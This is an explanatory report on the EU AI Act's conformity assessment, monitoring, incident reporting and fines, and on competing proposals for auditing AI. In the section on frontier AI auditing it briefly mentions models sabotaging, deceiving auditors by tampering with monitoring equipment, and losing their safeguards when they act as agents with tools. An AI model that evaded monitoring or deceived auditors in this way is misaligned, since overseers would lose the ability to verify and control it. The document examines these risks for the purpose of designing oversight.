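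Access to the model itself is harder to get. The notified body qualifies only if it needs access to assess conformity, has tried all other reasonable means without success, and gives reasons for its request. It may then see the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical values learned in training). EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. In most cases, the assessor will therefore probably feed the system photographs and record the matches without examining the model. This can measure error rates but could miss a fault that appears only with rare inputs.

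If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and gives the assessment's conclusions and any conditions. If the system fails, the notified body must explain why in detail. If the training data is at fault, the notified body must say what was wrong with it, and the company must retrain the system before applying again.

Article 44 limits a certificate to four years for Annex III systems, such as the stadium system, and to five years for AI in Annex I products. After a reassessment, the notified body can extend the certificate for further periods of the same length. The body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

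The notified body also carries out periodic audits to check that the company follows its approved quality management system. It can visit the premises where the company develops and tests the system, and can retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval between audits, so a notified body could comply with either a light or a demanding programme.

The annex is similarly brief about how to conduct the assessment. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes a planned European standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement. The standard is partly meant to make assessments consistent, because providers can choose among notified bodies and would otherwise have a reason to look for the least demanding one.

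### The 2026 changes to third-party assessment

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed the relevant harmonised standards. The original AI Act kept this option if the manufacturer also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. In 2026, the Parliament and Council added that manufacturers do not have to use a notified body merely because a product contains a high-risk AI component.

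The condition remains, however, and a manufacturer that has only partial AI standards to follow cannot meet it. The added sentence may therefore be of little use until a complete set of standards or specifications exists.

Under a related amendment, the product route no longer classifies AI as high-risk if the product containing it needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

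AI in machinery will follow the machinery regulation's procedures once the Commission has added the AI requirements to that regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to obtain the presumption of conformity. The AI Act will then provide no conformity assessment procedure for machinery, as Jacobs and colleagues note is the case for vehicles and other products.

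The third change concerns systems under the AI Office's supervision, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under a new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need before sale. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

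Few systems are likely to take this path, since it is open mainly to biometric systems. A typical case might be an emotion-recognition system that a large AI developer builds on its own model. The provider would still pay for the assessment, but it appears that it could not choose the assessor. Regulators elsewhere who worry about auditors trying to please their clients could use that arrangement more widely.

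### The declaration, the CE mark and the database

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the system's compliance. It then applies the CE mark. For software, this can be a digital mark that users reach through the interface.

If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark. A stadium owner can see from the number that an outside body examined the face-recognition system, while an employer sees only the CE mark on the CV tool. Employers who do not know about the number may assume that both products went through the same process.

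Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database before sale. Much of the database is public, but systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The provider of the X-ray software does not have to register it, because the AI Act requires registration only for Annex III systems.

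A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must register it too, and must state in the entry which of the Act's exemptions it relies on. Before the Digital Omnibus, it also had to include a short summary of its reasons, but the Parliament and Council removed that requirement to reduce paperwork. The provider must still write down its full reasoning before sale, and authorities can request it, but a researcher or a rejected applicant can no longer see in the database why the provider thinks the exemption applies.

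### Monitoring after sale

Tests before sale use old or invented cases, and customers may use a system on people and in places its provider did not expect. Article 72 therefore requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. The purpose, according to the definition Osborne Clarke reproduces, is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

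The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan in the technical file, but the Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers will have more freedom to design a plan that suits their business, but those with Annex III systems will have only three months between the guidance and the start of their duties, and authorities will find plans harder to compare.

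Suppose the CV company's monthly check in January finds that the tool shortlisted 28% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.71. The company has to investigate whether the tool is at fault or employers advertised an unusual mix of jobs that month. If it has reason to think the tool no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate, and inform the employers who use it.

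All of this depends on employers supplying the data. The company can count scores in its own logs, but it may not know which applicants were women or whom the employer interviewed. Deployers have a duty to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider, so a sensible contract would specify which figures they must send and how often.

### Reporting serious incidents

Some failures are serious enough that the provider must tell the authorities. The Act lists four kinds of serious incident:

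- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An AI system can cause an incident indirectly. If the X-ray software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist, trusting it, sends the patient home, the software has contributed to the harm even though a doctor made the decision.

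Providers have up to two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other incidents, according to Jones Walker (2025), a law firm. They must report sooner if they have already established that the system probably caused the harm. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

Medical devices already have their own system for reporting deaths and injuries, so *Article 73* of the AI Act requires their makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If diagnostic software missed a tumour, its maker would report this to the device authorities. Evidence that the software worked much worse for patients of one ethnic group might require a report under the AI Act. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office, which passes the information to the national authority.

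The fundamental-rights category is the hardest to apply. A death is usually obvious, but the CV company's ratio of 0.71 is not in itself a breach of the law. To know whether it has a serious incident, the company must judge whether its tool led employers to discriminate unlawfully. Reporting the incident would suggest to an authority that the company's customers may have broken the law, so the company has an incentive to conclude that the evidence is unclear. To get more of these reports, a regime could use a numerical trigger, such as a ratio below the provider's own threshold for two months in a row, so that the duty to report did not depend on a legal opinion.

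### The authorities' powers

A market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and the data sets that a provider used. It can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has found other methods of checking insufficient. The authority can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. It can also act when a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, or when a system complies with the Act but still endangers people.

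The Digital Omnibus sets out stronger procedures for the AI Office. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection, although they may need a national judge's authorisation first. The office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and preserve data. It can also appoint independent auditors to help. If the company offers to change its conduct, the office can make those commitments binding and close the case.

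A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to investigate. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the company's system may stay on sale in the meantime.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended Act, lists two ways for members of the public to start the process. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, and they can obtain an explanation of an individual decision that relied on an Annex III system. A rejected job applicant would request that explanation from the employer, and it should cover the part the CV tool played in the decision.

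### Fines

The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for prohibited practices. A provider that breaks its main duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3%, and one that gives authorities misleading information faces up to €7.5 million or 1%.

For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaking its main duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure, so the CV company could pay at most €150,000 if its turnover is €5 million.

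The Digital Omnibus extended the lower ceiling on fines to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than medium-sized ones. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million. It may be fair to spare smaller firms a ruinous penalty, but a provider's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a small company can sell a screening tool to thousands of employers.

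The duties that carry the €15 million ceiling do not include monitoring after sale or incident reporting. Member states set the penalties for neglecting those, so the penalty for hiding an incident could vary by country. The Parliament and Council avoided this problem for the AI Office by letting it impose fines up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for a breach of any applicable provision. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make the company cooperate or comply.

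### When an update requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when assessed. If anyone later makes a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, giving it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos.

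Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The tool has a new purpose, and the original assessment covered neither the new data nor the video feature. The retailer made the changes, so it becomes the provider and must carry out the new assessment. It also becomes responsible for a technical file and a quality management system, even if its personnel department thought it was only adjusting some software.

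A contrasting example is a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of dying or suffering complications after surgery. Its provider recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had already described this kind of update in a plan for controlling changes. Schnurr concludes that the update is probably not a substantial modification, so the system does not need a new assessment.

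Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical file. The provider has to describe how the system will change and set limits on the changes. For example, the CV company could plan to retrain its model every six months on the same kind of data and release the new version only if the ratio stayed above 0.80. If the plan promised only "regular improvements", an assessor could not tell what the company might later sell.

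Many ordinary updates fall between these two cases. Schnurr gives four variations on the retailer's tool that could go either way.

| Change | Why the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, not only entry-level shop jobs | The purpose is still recruitment, but the tool now affects more people |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups |
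| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's settings | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | The purpose stays the same, but predictive accuracy changes significantly |

The test in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, is whether a change creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk. The AI Act's definition depends only on whether the change affects compliance. Read literally, it could include an unplanned update that made the CV tool fairer. If authorities read it that way, companies might postpone useful corrections to avoid the paperwork. The Blue Guide reduces the burden by letting a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect.

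Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical devices already does for software. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also includes worked examples. Lists and examples would help with the easier cases, but they would be less useful when a hiring tool switches to a new general-purpose model, because the effect depends on the tool and has to be measured each time.

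If a system has a certificate, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. If the system is self-assessed, the provider alone decides whether a change needs a new assessment, and an authority may learn of the change only if something goes wrong.

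Before selling a system, providers can also influence whether later changes will require reassessment. Schnurr points out that a broad first assessment leaves more room for changes, while a narrow one is cheaper but makes reassessment more likely. A retailer buying a hiring tool would do well to ask which changes the vendor's assessment covers, since the retailer may have to pay for the next assessment.

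In the hospital example, other systems also use the risk score, including one that suggests doses of anaesthetic and one that warns nurses when a patient's condition is getting worse. Their providers tested them with the old scores. After the recalibration, the warning system could miss patients it would previously have caught, even though nobody has changed it and none of the systems has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but each provider sees only part of the chain. The hospital is probably best placed to test the whole chain, but the rules on substantial modification do not require it to.

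General-purpose systems are harder still, because they usually have no earlier conformity assessment to compare a change against. It is unclear whether a company becomes a provider when its recruiters, who have been using an office chatbot to summarise CVs, start asking it to compare candidates. An AI agent with access to a company's files might even start sorting applicants while carrying out a broader instruction. Schnurr doubts that the present rule can deal with this last case, because it depends on a person having changed the system's purpose, and there may be no such person.

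## Three views on whether other audit regimes should copy it

People who have studied the European procedure disagree about whether anyone else should adopt it. Some would build on it, because it gives auditors a file to check and a company to hold responsible. Others object that most providers assess themselves and that the public never sees the result. A third group would instead put the effort into existing industry laws and checks after release, or into audits of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models.

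### The case for building on the Act

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, examined the role of auditing in the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They concluded that the Commission was proposing a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, "albeit in other words", although the word "audit" hardly appears outside the annexes.

On one view, an audit is any structured check of a person, organisation or system against principles, rules or norms. By that definition, internal control is an internal audit, and a notified body's examination is close to an external one. Monitoring after sale works like continuous auditing, with checks that go on while the system is in use. A country that copied the Act would therefore get a full set of audit roles, with somebody assigned to each.

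Until then, regulators had mostly encouraged AI companies to adopt voluntary ethics principles. As Mökander and colleagues point out, those principles did not specify which metrics to judge a system by or who was accountable when it failed. The Act leaves many of the metrics to the provider, but the signed declaration identifies who is accountable. The company that sells the CV-screening tool must also keep its test reports, including the failed one from March. Without the Act, the company might never have run that test, or might have deleted the result.

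Such a record is useful even if the assessment behind it was poor. An authority can compare the file with the product and fine a company that misleads it. Years later, an auditor can see what the company knew and decided. Mökander and colleagues particularly value the disclosure of design choices, such as which definition of fairness a company used. They would let companies make that choice within the law, as long as they document it, and they want regulators to advise companies on how to choose.

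According to Mökander and colleagues, the Commission let most providers assess themselves because few people yet knew how to audit AI and providers were best placed to step in early in development. They add that outside auditors usually cannot see a company's internal processes and so have little influence on design. The CV company's own engineers traced the low scores to career breaks and retrained the model within two months. An outside auditor would probably have seen only the finished product, which would have cost more to change.

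The procedure also uses institutions that already exist. Most EU countries had a national accreditation body before the Act, and all of them had authorities checking other products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different kind of audit for leading AI developers, but still cites the CE mark as an effective combination of self-declaration and third-party assessment. Manufacturers need the mark to reach the European market, retailers ask for the paperwork, insurers take it into account when setting prices, and authorities can order recalls.

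Brundage and colleagues also conclude from the growth of product-testing laboratories that enough demand can eventually produce qualified assessors. If the same happens in AI, a government could start with self-assessment while outside assessors are scarce and require more outside assessment later. The AI Act allows this, since the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to more uses.

Mökander and colleagues asked for vague terms to be replaced with verifiable criteria. For example, the 2021 draft required data sets to be "free of errors", which is rarely possible, and the final Act only requires the provider to minimize errors as far as it can. They also pointed out that the draft did not specify how often a notified body must audit a provider's quality management system, and the final Act does not specify this either.

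Two of their suggestions would change self-assessment a good deal. Providers could be required to publish how they assessed a system, including the trade-offs they made, and independent auditors could carry out ad hoc checks of providers' quality management systems. A government could add both to the European procedure without replacing it, which is probably the best argument for starting from a flawed model.

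In 2022, Oxford researchers including Mökander published capAI, a procedure to help companies properly assess their own AI systems against the draft EU AI Act. It has three parts. The first is an internal review protocol, which covers design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and stays inside the company. The second is a summary datasheet with information for the EU database. The third is an optional scorecard for customers and the public, which covers the system's purpose, values, data and governance. An employer choosing between two CV tools could compare their scorecards, although the tools' developers would have written them.

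Some companies may want to go further than the law requires, for much the same reasons that food companies advertise healthy ingredients. Mökander and colleagues expect demand for voluntary "ethics-based" audits, which check a company against standards stricter than the legal minimum. They suggest an independent body could authorise auditors to check whether companies follow their own codes of conduct. Otherwise, a company could pick the principles that suit what it already does.

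Supporters also argue that such duties need not hold companies back. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, cites research by Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who describe the Act as setting "guardrails, not barriers". They argue that clear legal duties and greater public trust could make companies more confident about using AI. A hospital, for instance, might be more willing to buy diagnostic software if it knew what the maker had to test and who was responsible for the result.

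### The case that it is too weak to count as an audit

Mökander and colleagues admit that enforcement is less strict than it appears, mainly because most providers check their own systems. They regard this as a fault to repair. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues reply that the Act does not create an audit ecosystem, because it leaves out researchers, journalists and civil society organisations.

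Their argument depends on the difference between compliance and oversight. A provider that assesses its own system tries to show that it meets the rules, while an independent researcher looks for harm, including harm the rule-makers did not anticipate. The CV company compared men with women because it had listed that risk in its register. If it had never thought about applicants who went to school in a refugee camp, its assessment could be complete and still miss harm to them. An organisation that helps refugees find work might notice that harm within weeks.

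A provider also has reasons not to look closely for problems. Hartmann and colleagues expect some developers to ignore findings that threaten their business. They also warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses a favourable audit to make a harmful system look acceptable. The CV company could have done this in March by choosing the metric on which its tool showed no disparity. Mökander and colleagues recommend documenting such choices, but this helps only if someone independent reads the documentation.

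Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) make a similar case in *Outsider Oversight*, mainly about the United States. They argue that internal audits address the concerns of regulators and customers, whose interests may differ from those of the people a system affects. A company that makes policing software naturally puts the police first, although residents' safety also depends on how the software works. The CV tool's customer is the employer, not the applicant. Raji and colleagues add that internal auditors can drift towards problems that are easy to measure. A company might keep improving its tool's fairness score without asking whether the tool can identify good employees.

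Hiring an outside firm does not necessarily solve this. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, ranging from organic food labels to nursing-home inspections. They conclude that a third-party audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and faces few consequences afterwards. The AI Act's notified bodies do better on access and consequences, because they can demand data and refuse a certificate. However, the company selling face recognition to football stadiums can normally choose its notified body and pays for the assessment.

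For most systems no outsider is involved before sale, and the public cannot inspect the technical file afterwards. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with the Digital Services Act, which gives approved academic researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act gives researchers no such right, even for high-risk systems, so a university or newspaper that suspects a problem has to rely on what the company chooses to share.

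Hartmann and colleagues doubt that documents would be enough anyway. They cite an algorithm used by Austria's employment service, which researchers had to audit from documents because nobody had published the model. An auditor in that position cannot check whether the documents are accurate. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want outsiders to have at least "black-box" access, meaning they can give a system inputs and record its outputs without seeing inside it. With this access, a university team could have sent the CV tool thousands of pairs of CVs that differed only in a career break, and would probably have found the problem from the March test without the company's files or code.

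A deeper objection is that conformity assessment examines a product, but whether the product respects people's rights also depends on where and how it is used. An engineer can measure the gap in a machine guard, which is the same in every factory, whereas a CV tool may or may not discriminate depending on who applies, what the job requires and what the recruiter does with the score. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this concern about the draft in 2021, pointing out that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules and that providers would then assess themselves against them. Hartmann and colleagues add that industry has far more influence on standards than civil society does, and that fixed standards are poorly suited to ethical questions whose answers depend on the setting.

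These critics propose fairly concrete alternatives. Hartmann and colleagues would give independent researchers access to high-risk systems, protect them from lawsuits and publish audit results, except for genuine trade secrets. Legal protection matters because companies have resisted such research. Raji and colleagues mention that Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or pay auditors from a central fund, and they suggest a board to oversee the profession. They also want a national system for reporting harm, so that auditors know where to look.

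Raji and colleagues also want auditors to answer narrower questions. An auditor could ask, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?", which is too vague to audit. Mökander and colleagues want something similar from the AI Act, which suggests that the two camps disagree less about what an audit should cover than about who should carry it out.

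Outside audits have weaknesses too. Hartmann and colleagues accept that researchers and campaigners may lack the skills, money or time to examine complicated systems, and that relying on them could shift work away from the companies that cause the harm. Outsiders can also pick whichever metric makes a system look bad, but Hartmann and colleagues think this is less worrying than a company choosing the metric, because other researchers could repeat the outsiders' test.

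The dispute continued during the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register Annex III systems they had decided were not high-risk. Niestadt reports that civil society groups wrote to legislators in February 2026 asking them to restore the requirement. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also objected, and Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech said the Commission's changes would further weaken already weak transparency requirements. The legislators kept the registration requirement and dropped only the summary of the provider's reasons.

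### The case for auditing something else, or at another time

Both previous arguments assume that the individual AI system is the right thing to assess. Some businesses would rather rely on the laws that already govern their industries. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations wrote to the Parliament and Council to warn of overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. According to Niestadt, they wanted AI rules for products already covered by EU safety law to go into those product laws.

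A regulator that already assesses medical devices knows how radiologists work and what happens when they miss a tumour. It can set an accuracy requirement for chest X-ray software, whereas a law that covers hiring, policing and medicine together can only require an "appropriate" level. The manufacturer also deals with one set of rules. European legislators accepted part of the argument for specialist regulators when they moved AI in machinery to the machinery regulation.

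The argument is weaker where an industry has no product-safety law to put the rules in, as with the CV tool. Employment law forbids discrimination but does not specify how a software company should test for it. Moving the rules also risks losing protections. According to Niestadt, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to sectoral laws, such as the medical devices law, could leave the AI Act's high-risk safeguards without effect.

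Liability is another alternative to approval before sale. If a company has to compensate the people its product harms, it has a reason to find faults that no regulator listed. It can also decide how best to spend its safety budget. But this only works if the people harmed can sue. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could therefore sue under it, while a job applicant rejected by a biased CV tool would have to rely on discrimination law and have some evidence that the tool was to blame.

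Checks after release let inspectors see how people actually use a system and concentrate on the worst cases. Raji and colleagues found that public inspectors with limited resources often choose their targets based on complaints or signs of risk, as US drug regulators do with reports of side effects. They use this finding to argue for better-targeted audits and do not suggest dropping checks before release. An authority with ten inspectors might do more good by investigating the five hiring tools that attract the most complaints than by skimming 200 technical files. But complaints would miss the applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

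Brundage and colleagues would change what is audited rather than when. They want outside auditors to examine the companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the most capable. They reason that a hiring tool, a coding assistant and an office chatbot may all run on the same model, so improving the model can make all three safer. They also argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model or system.

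The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in seeing more audits.

The proposed auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would check each company's safety claims and compare its practices with the law, its policies and good industry practice. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models and new laws in California and New York cover many of the same risks. Brundage and colleagues want independent people with access to confidential information to verify what companies say about these risks.

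They insist on auditing the whole company because an auditor can be right about one system and still wrong about the danger. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the public product, while the company uses a riskier version internally.
- The company changes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply even though the model is the same.
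- Parts that seem safe separately become dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can use several tools as an agent.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected server and run it without its safeguards.

A European conformity assessment could miss all four. It covers a particular system with a particular purpose, and a model that a developer uses only for its own research would not normally undergo one. The Act does require checks on the company's quality management system, but mainly to establish whether the company can produce compliant high-risk systems. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors examine computing hardware to find out whether the company has trained models it did not disclose. The auditors would interview staff too, since a written safety policy does not show whether managers follow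 it when a release is late.

They propose four levels of audit, so that readers can tell how much an auditor's conclusion is worth.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through queries, with some internal information | Undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
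| 2: moderate | Months | Parts of the systems' inner workings, safety documents, computing records, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

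The CV company's internal control would not reach even level 1, because no outsider takes part. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they counted a few recent assessments as level 1. One was a review by the research organisation METR of the AI developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

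An AI system can change within days of an audit, so they would also have a certificate state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, examine new models when the company trains or releases them, and use software to watch for daily changes. By comparison, the stadium system's certificate can last four years unless a change requires a new assessment.

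Brundage and colleagues would have private firms do most of this work, because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. A public body would set standards and discipline bad auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American listed companies. Like Raji and colleagues, they dislike letting companies choose and pay their auditors, and they call for urgent research on other ways to fund audits.

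They present their proposal as one layer of a larger system. An audit of the company behind a language model might find weak security or skipped safety tests, but it would not show an Irish employer whether a CV tool built on that model treats women fairly, so somebody would still have to test the tool. A government could therefore adopt both their proposal and the European procedure if it had the money and staff.

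### What the disagreement depends on

Part of the disagreement is about whom an audit should serve. Mökander and colleagues mostly want companies and regulators to know whether a system meets the rules, while Hartmann and colleagues want the people affected by a system to be able to find out what it does to them. Evidence cannot settle this question, but it can help with five others.

Whether companies assess themselves honestly and competently matters most for anyone copying the Act, since most Annex III systems have no other check before sale. Supporters expect the signed declaration, the fines and the chance of an inspection to keep most providers careful. If they are wrong, a copied procedure would produce many files that nobody should trust.

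Replacing self-assessment with outside assessment helps only if the assessors are good. Hartmann, Raji, Brundage and their colleagues all want more outside scrutiny, but they worry about auditors who depend on the companies they examine. There may also be too few qualified assessors, whoever pays them.

Any assessor, inside or outside the company, needs something definite to assess. An assessor can check fairly easily whether a company has kept its logs, but it is much harder to check whether a system is "appropriately" accurate or whether the remaining risk to people's rights is acceptable, and two competent assessors might disagree.

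Money spent on technical files could instead pay for other protections, such as investigating complaints or concentrating on a few large developers. There is little reason not to require a file if it is cheap and leads companies to fix faults, but the case for those alternatives becomes much stronger if it is expensive and changes nothing.

Finally, the procedure may not work as well outside Europe. The EU has accreditation bodies, market surveillance authorities and standards organisations, and companies will put up with a lot of paperwork to sell there. A smaller country could easily copy the text of the Act, but it might lack people to review the documentation and a market valuable enough to persuade foreign companies to write it.

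## Whether providers can be relied on to assess themselves

The argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system better than anyone else, that fines and lawsuits make a false declaration expensive, and that authorities can demand the technical file later, so a careless provider may get caught.

These premises depend on one another. A fine deters a provider only if it expects an authority to check its compliance, and the authority can read a technical file only if the provider has written one. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk does not have to write this file. Hartmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who argues that self-assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards do not provide enough oversight. Nobody can test that claim directly until the high-risk duties apply, but there is evidence from companies preparing for the Act, a hiring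 law in New York City and ordinary CE-marked goods.

### What providers know about their own systems

A provider usually knows its own software best, but the Act also requires it to identify risks to people's rights, which takes a different kind of knowledge.

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how companies and public bodies assess high-risk AI. It draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups or interviews.

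None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

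These gaps could affect what a provider tests. Suppose a job recommendation system, one of the kinds in the study, keeps recommending care work to a nurse who wants to retrain as an electrician. It might treat male and female nurses identically and pass every bias test, while still narrowing the nurse's choice of occupation. A provider that had never thought of the right to choose an occupation would not put this risk in its register.

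Many interviewees relied on human oversight to deal with risks. One, whose organisation develops and uses a system that supports social insurance decisions, said a person makes the decision but might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion. FRA also found few safeguards that providers could copy with any confidence that they worked.

The study is limited evidence against self-assessment. The interviews took place before the duties applied and before the Commission had issued guidance on high-risk systems, and 38 interviews cannot show how common a failing is. Awareness of discrimination had also improved since FRA's similar study in 2020, and several interviewees thought the Act would help them build better systems. Still, the study suggests that not knowing what to look for may be a bigger problem than dishonesty, and larger fines do not fix that lack of knowledge.

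### How a listed system escapes the high-risk duties

Before assessing its system, a provider has to decide whether the duties apply at all. Article 6(3) lets it treat a system with a use listed in Annex III as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, illustrated here with examples from hiring:

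- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by job reference number.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as correcting the grammar in a recruiter's finished interview notes.
- It detects patterns in human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them. It might flag an interviewer who marks much more harshly than colleagues.
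- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating CVs.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or behaviour. The CV-screening tool from the earlier examples does this by scoring each applicant, so it cannot use the exemption, even though helping recruiters decide which applications to read first may sound preparatory.

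*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. Arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice would therefore not help the company.

The exemption is valuable because it spares the provider the Annex IV file, quality management system and conformity assessment. The provider must still write down its reasons and register the system. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what goes into the public database in each case.

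| Information in the database | High-risk system | Exempt system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, purpose and whether it is still on sale | Yes | Yes |
| Grounds for the exemption | Not applicable | Only which of the four conditions applies |
| Data the system uses and how it operates | Short description | No |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes, except in policing and migration | No |
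| EU countries where the system is available | Yes | No |

The requirements in the last row changed in 2026. Statewatch's *Annex II*, which reproduces the earlier wording, shows that providers of exempt systems had to list the countries where each system was available. The Digital Omnibus removed this requirement, along with the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. An Irish inspector who wants to check exempt hiring tools will no longer be able to see from the database which ones are on sale in Ireland.

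The European Parliament and Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the same recital that explains the simplification. Providers already have to write down their full reasoning, so publishing a summary would have added very little work. FRA points out that providers of systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control do not even have to register which condition they rely on.

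FRA's interviews also suggest that providers will make mistakes when deciding whether their systems are high-risk. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it did not process personal data, and another because safeguards had removed the risks. Neither reason is among the four conditions. An asylum seeker could lose protection if an official language-analysis tool that helps decide where they come from makes an error and nobody corrects it, even though the tool's task might look preparatory.

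Some providers may never consider Article 6(3). One interviewee believed a hiring system was not AI because it did not use deep learning, and another expected companies to avoid the rules by saying they only used regression, an older statistical method. A provider that decides its product is not AI registers nothing, so nobody can find the mistake in the database.

FRA cites a 2023 study in which the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify more than 100 AI systems used by businesses. The organisation judged 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The study came out before legislators added the exemption, which gave providers another judgement to make.

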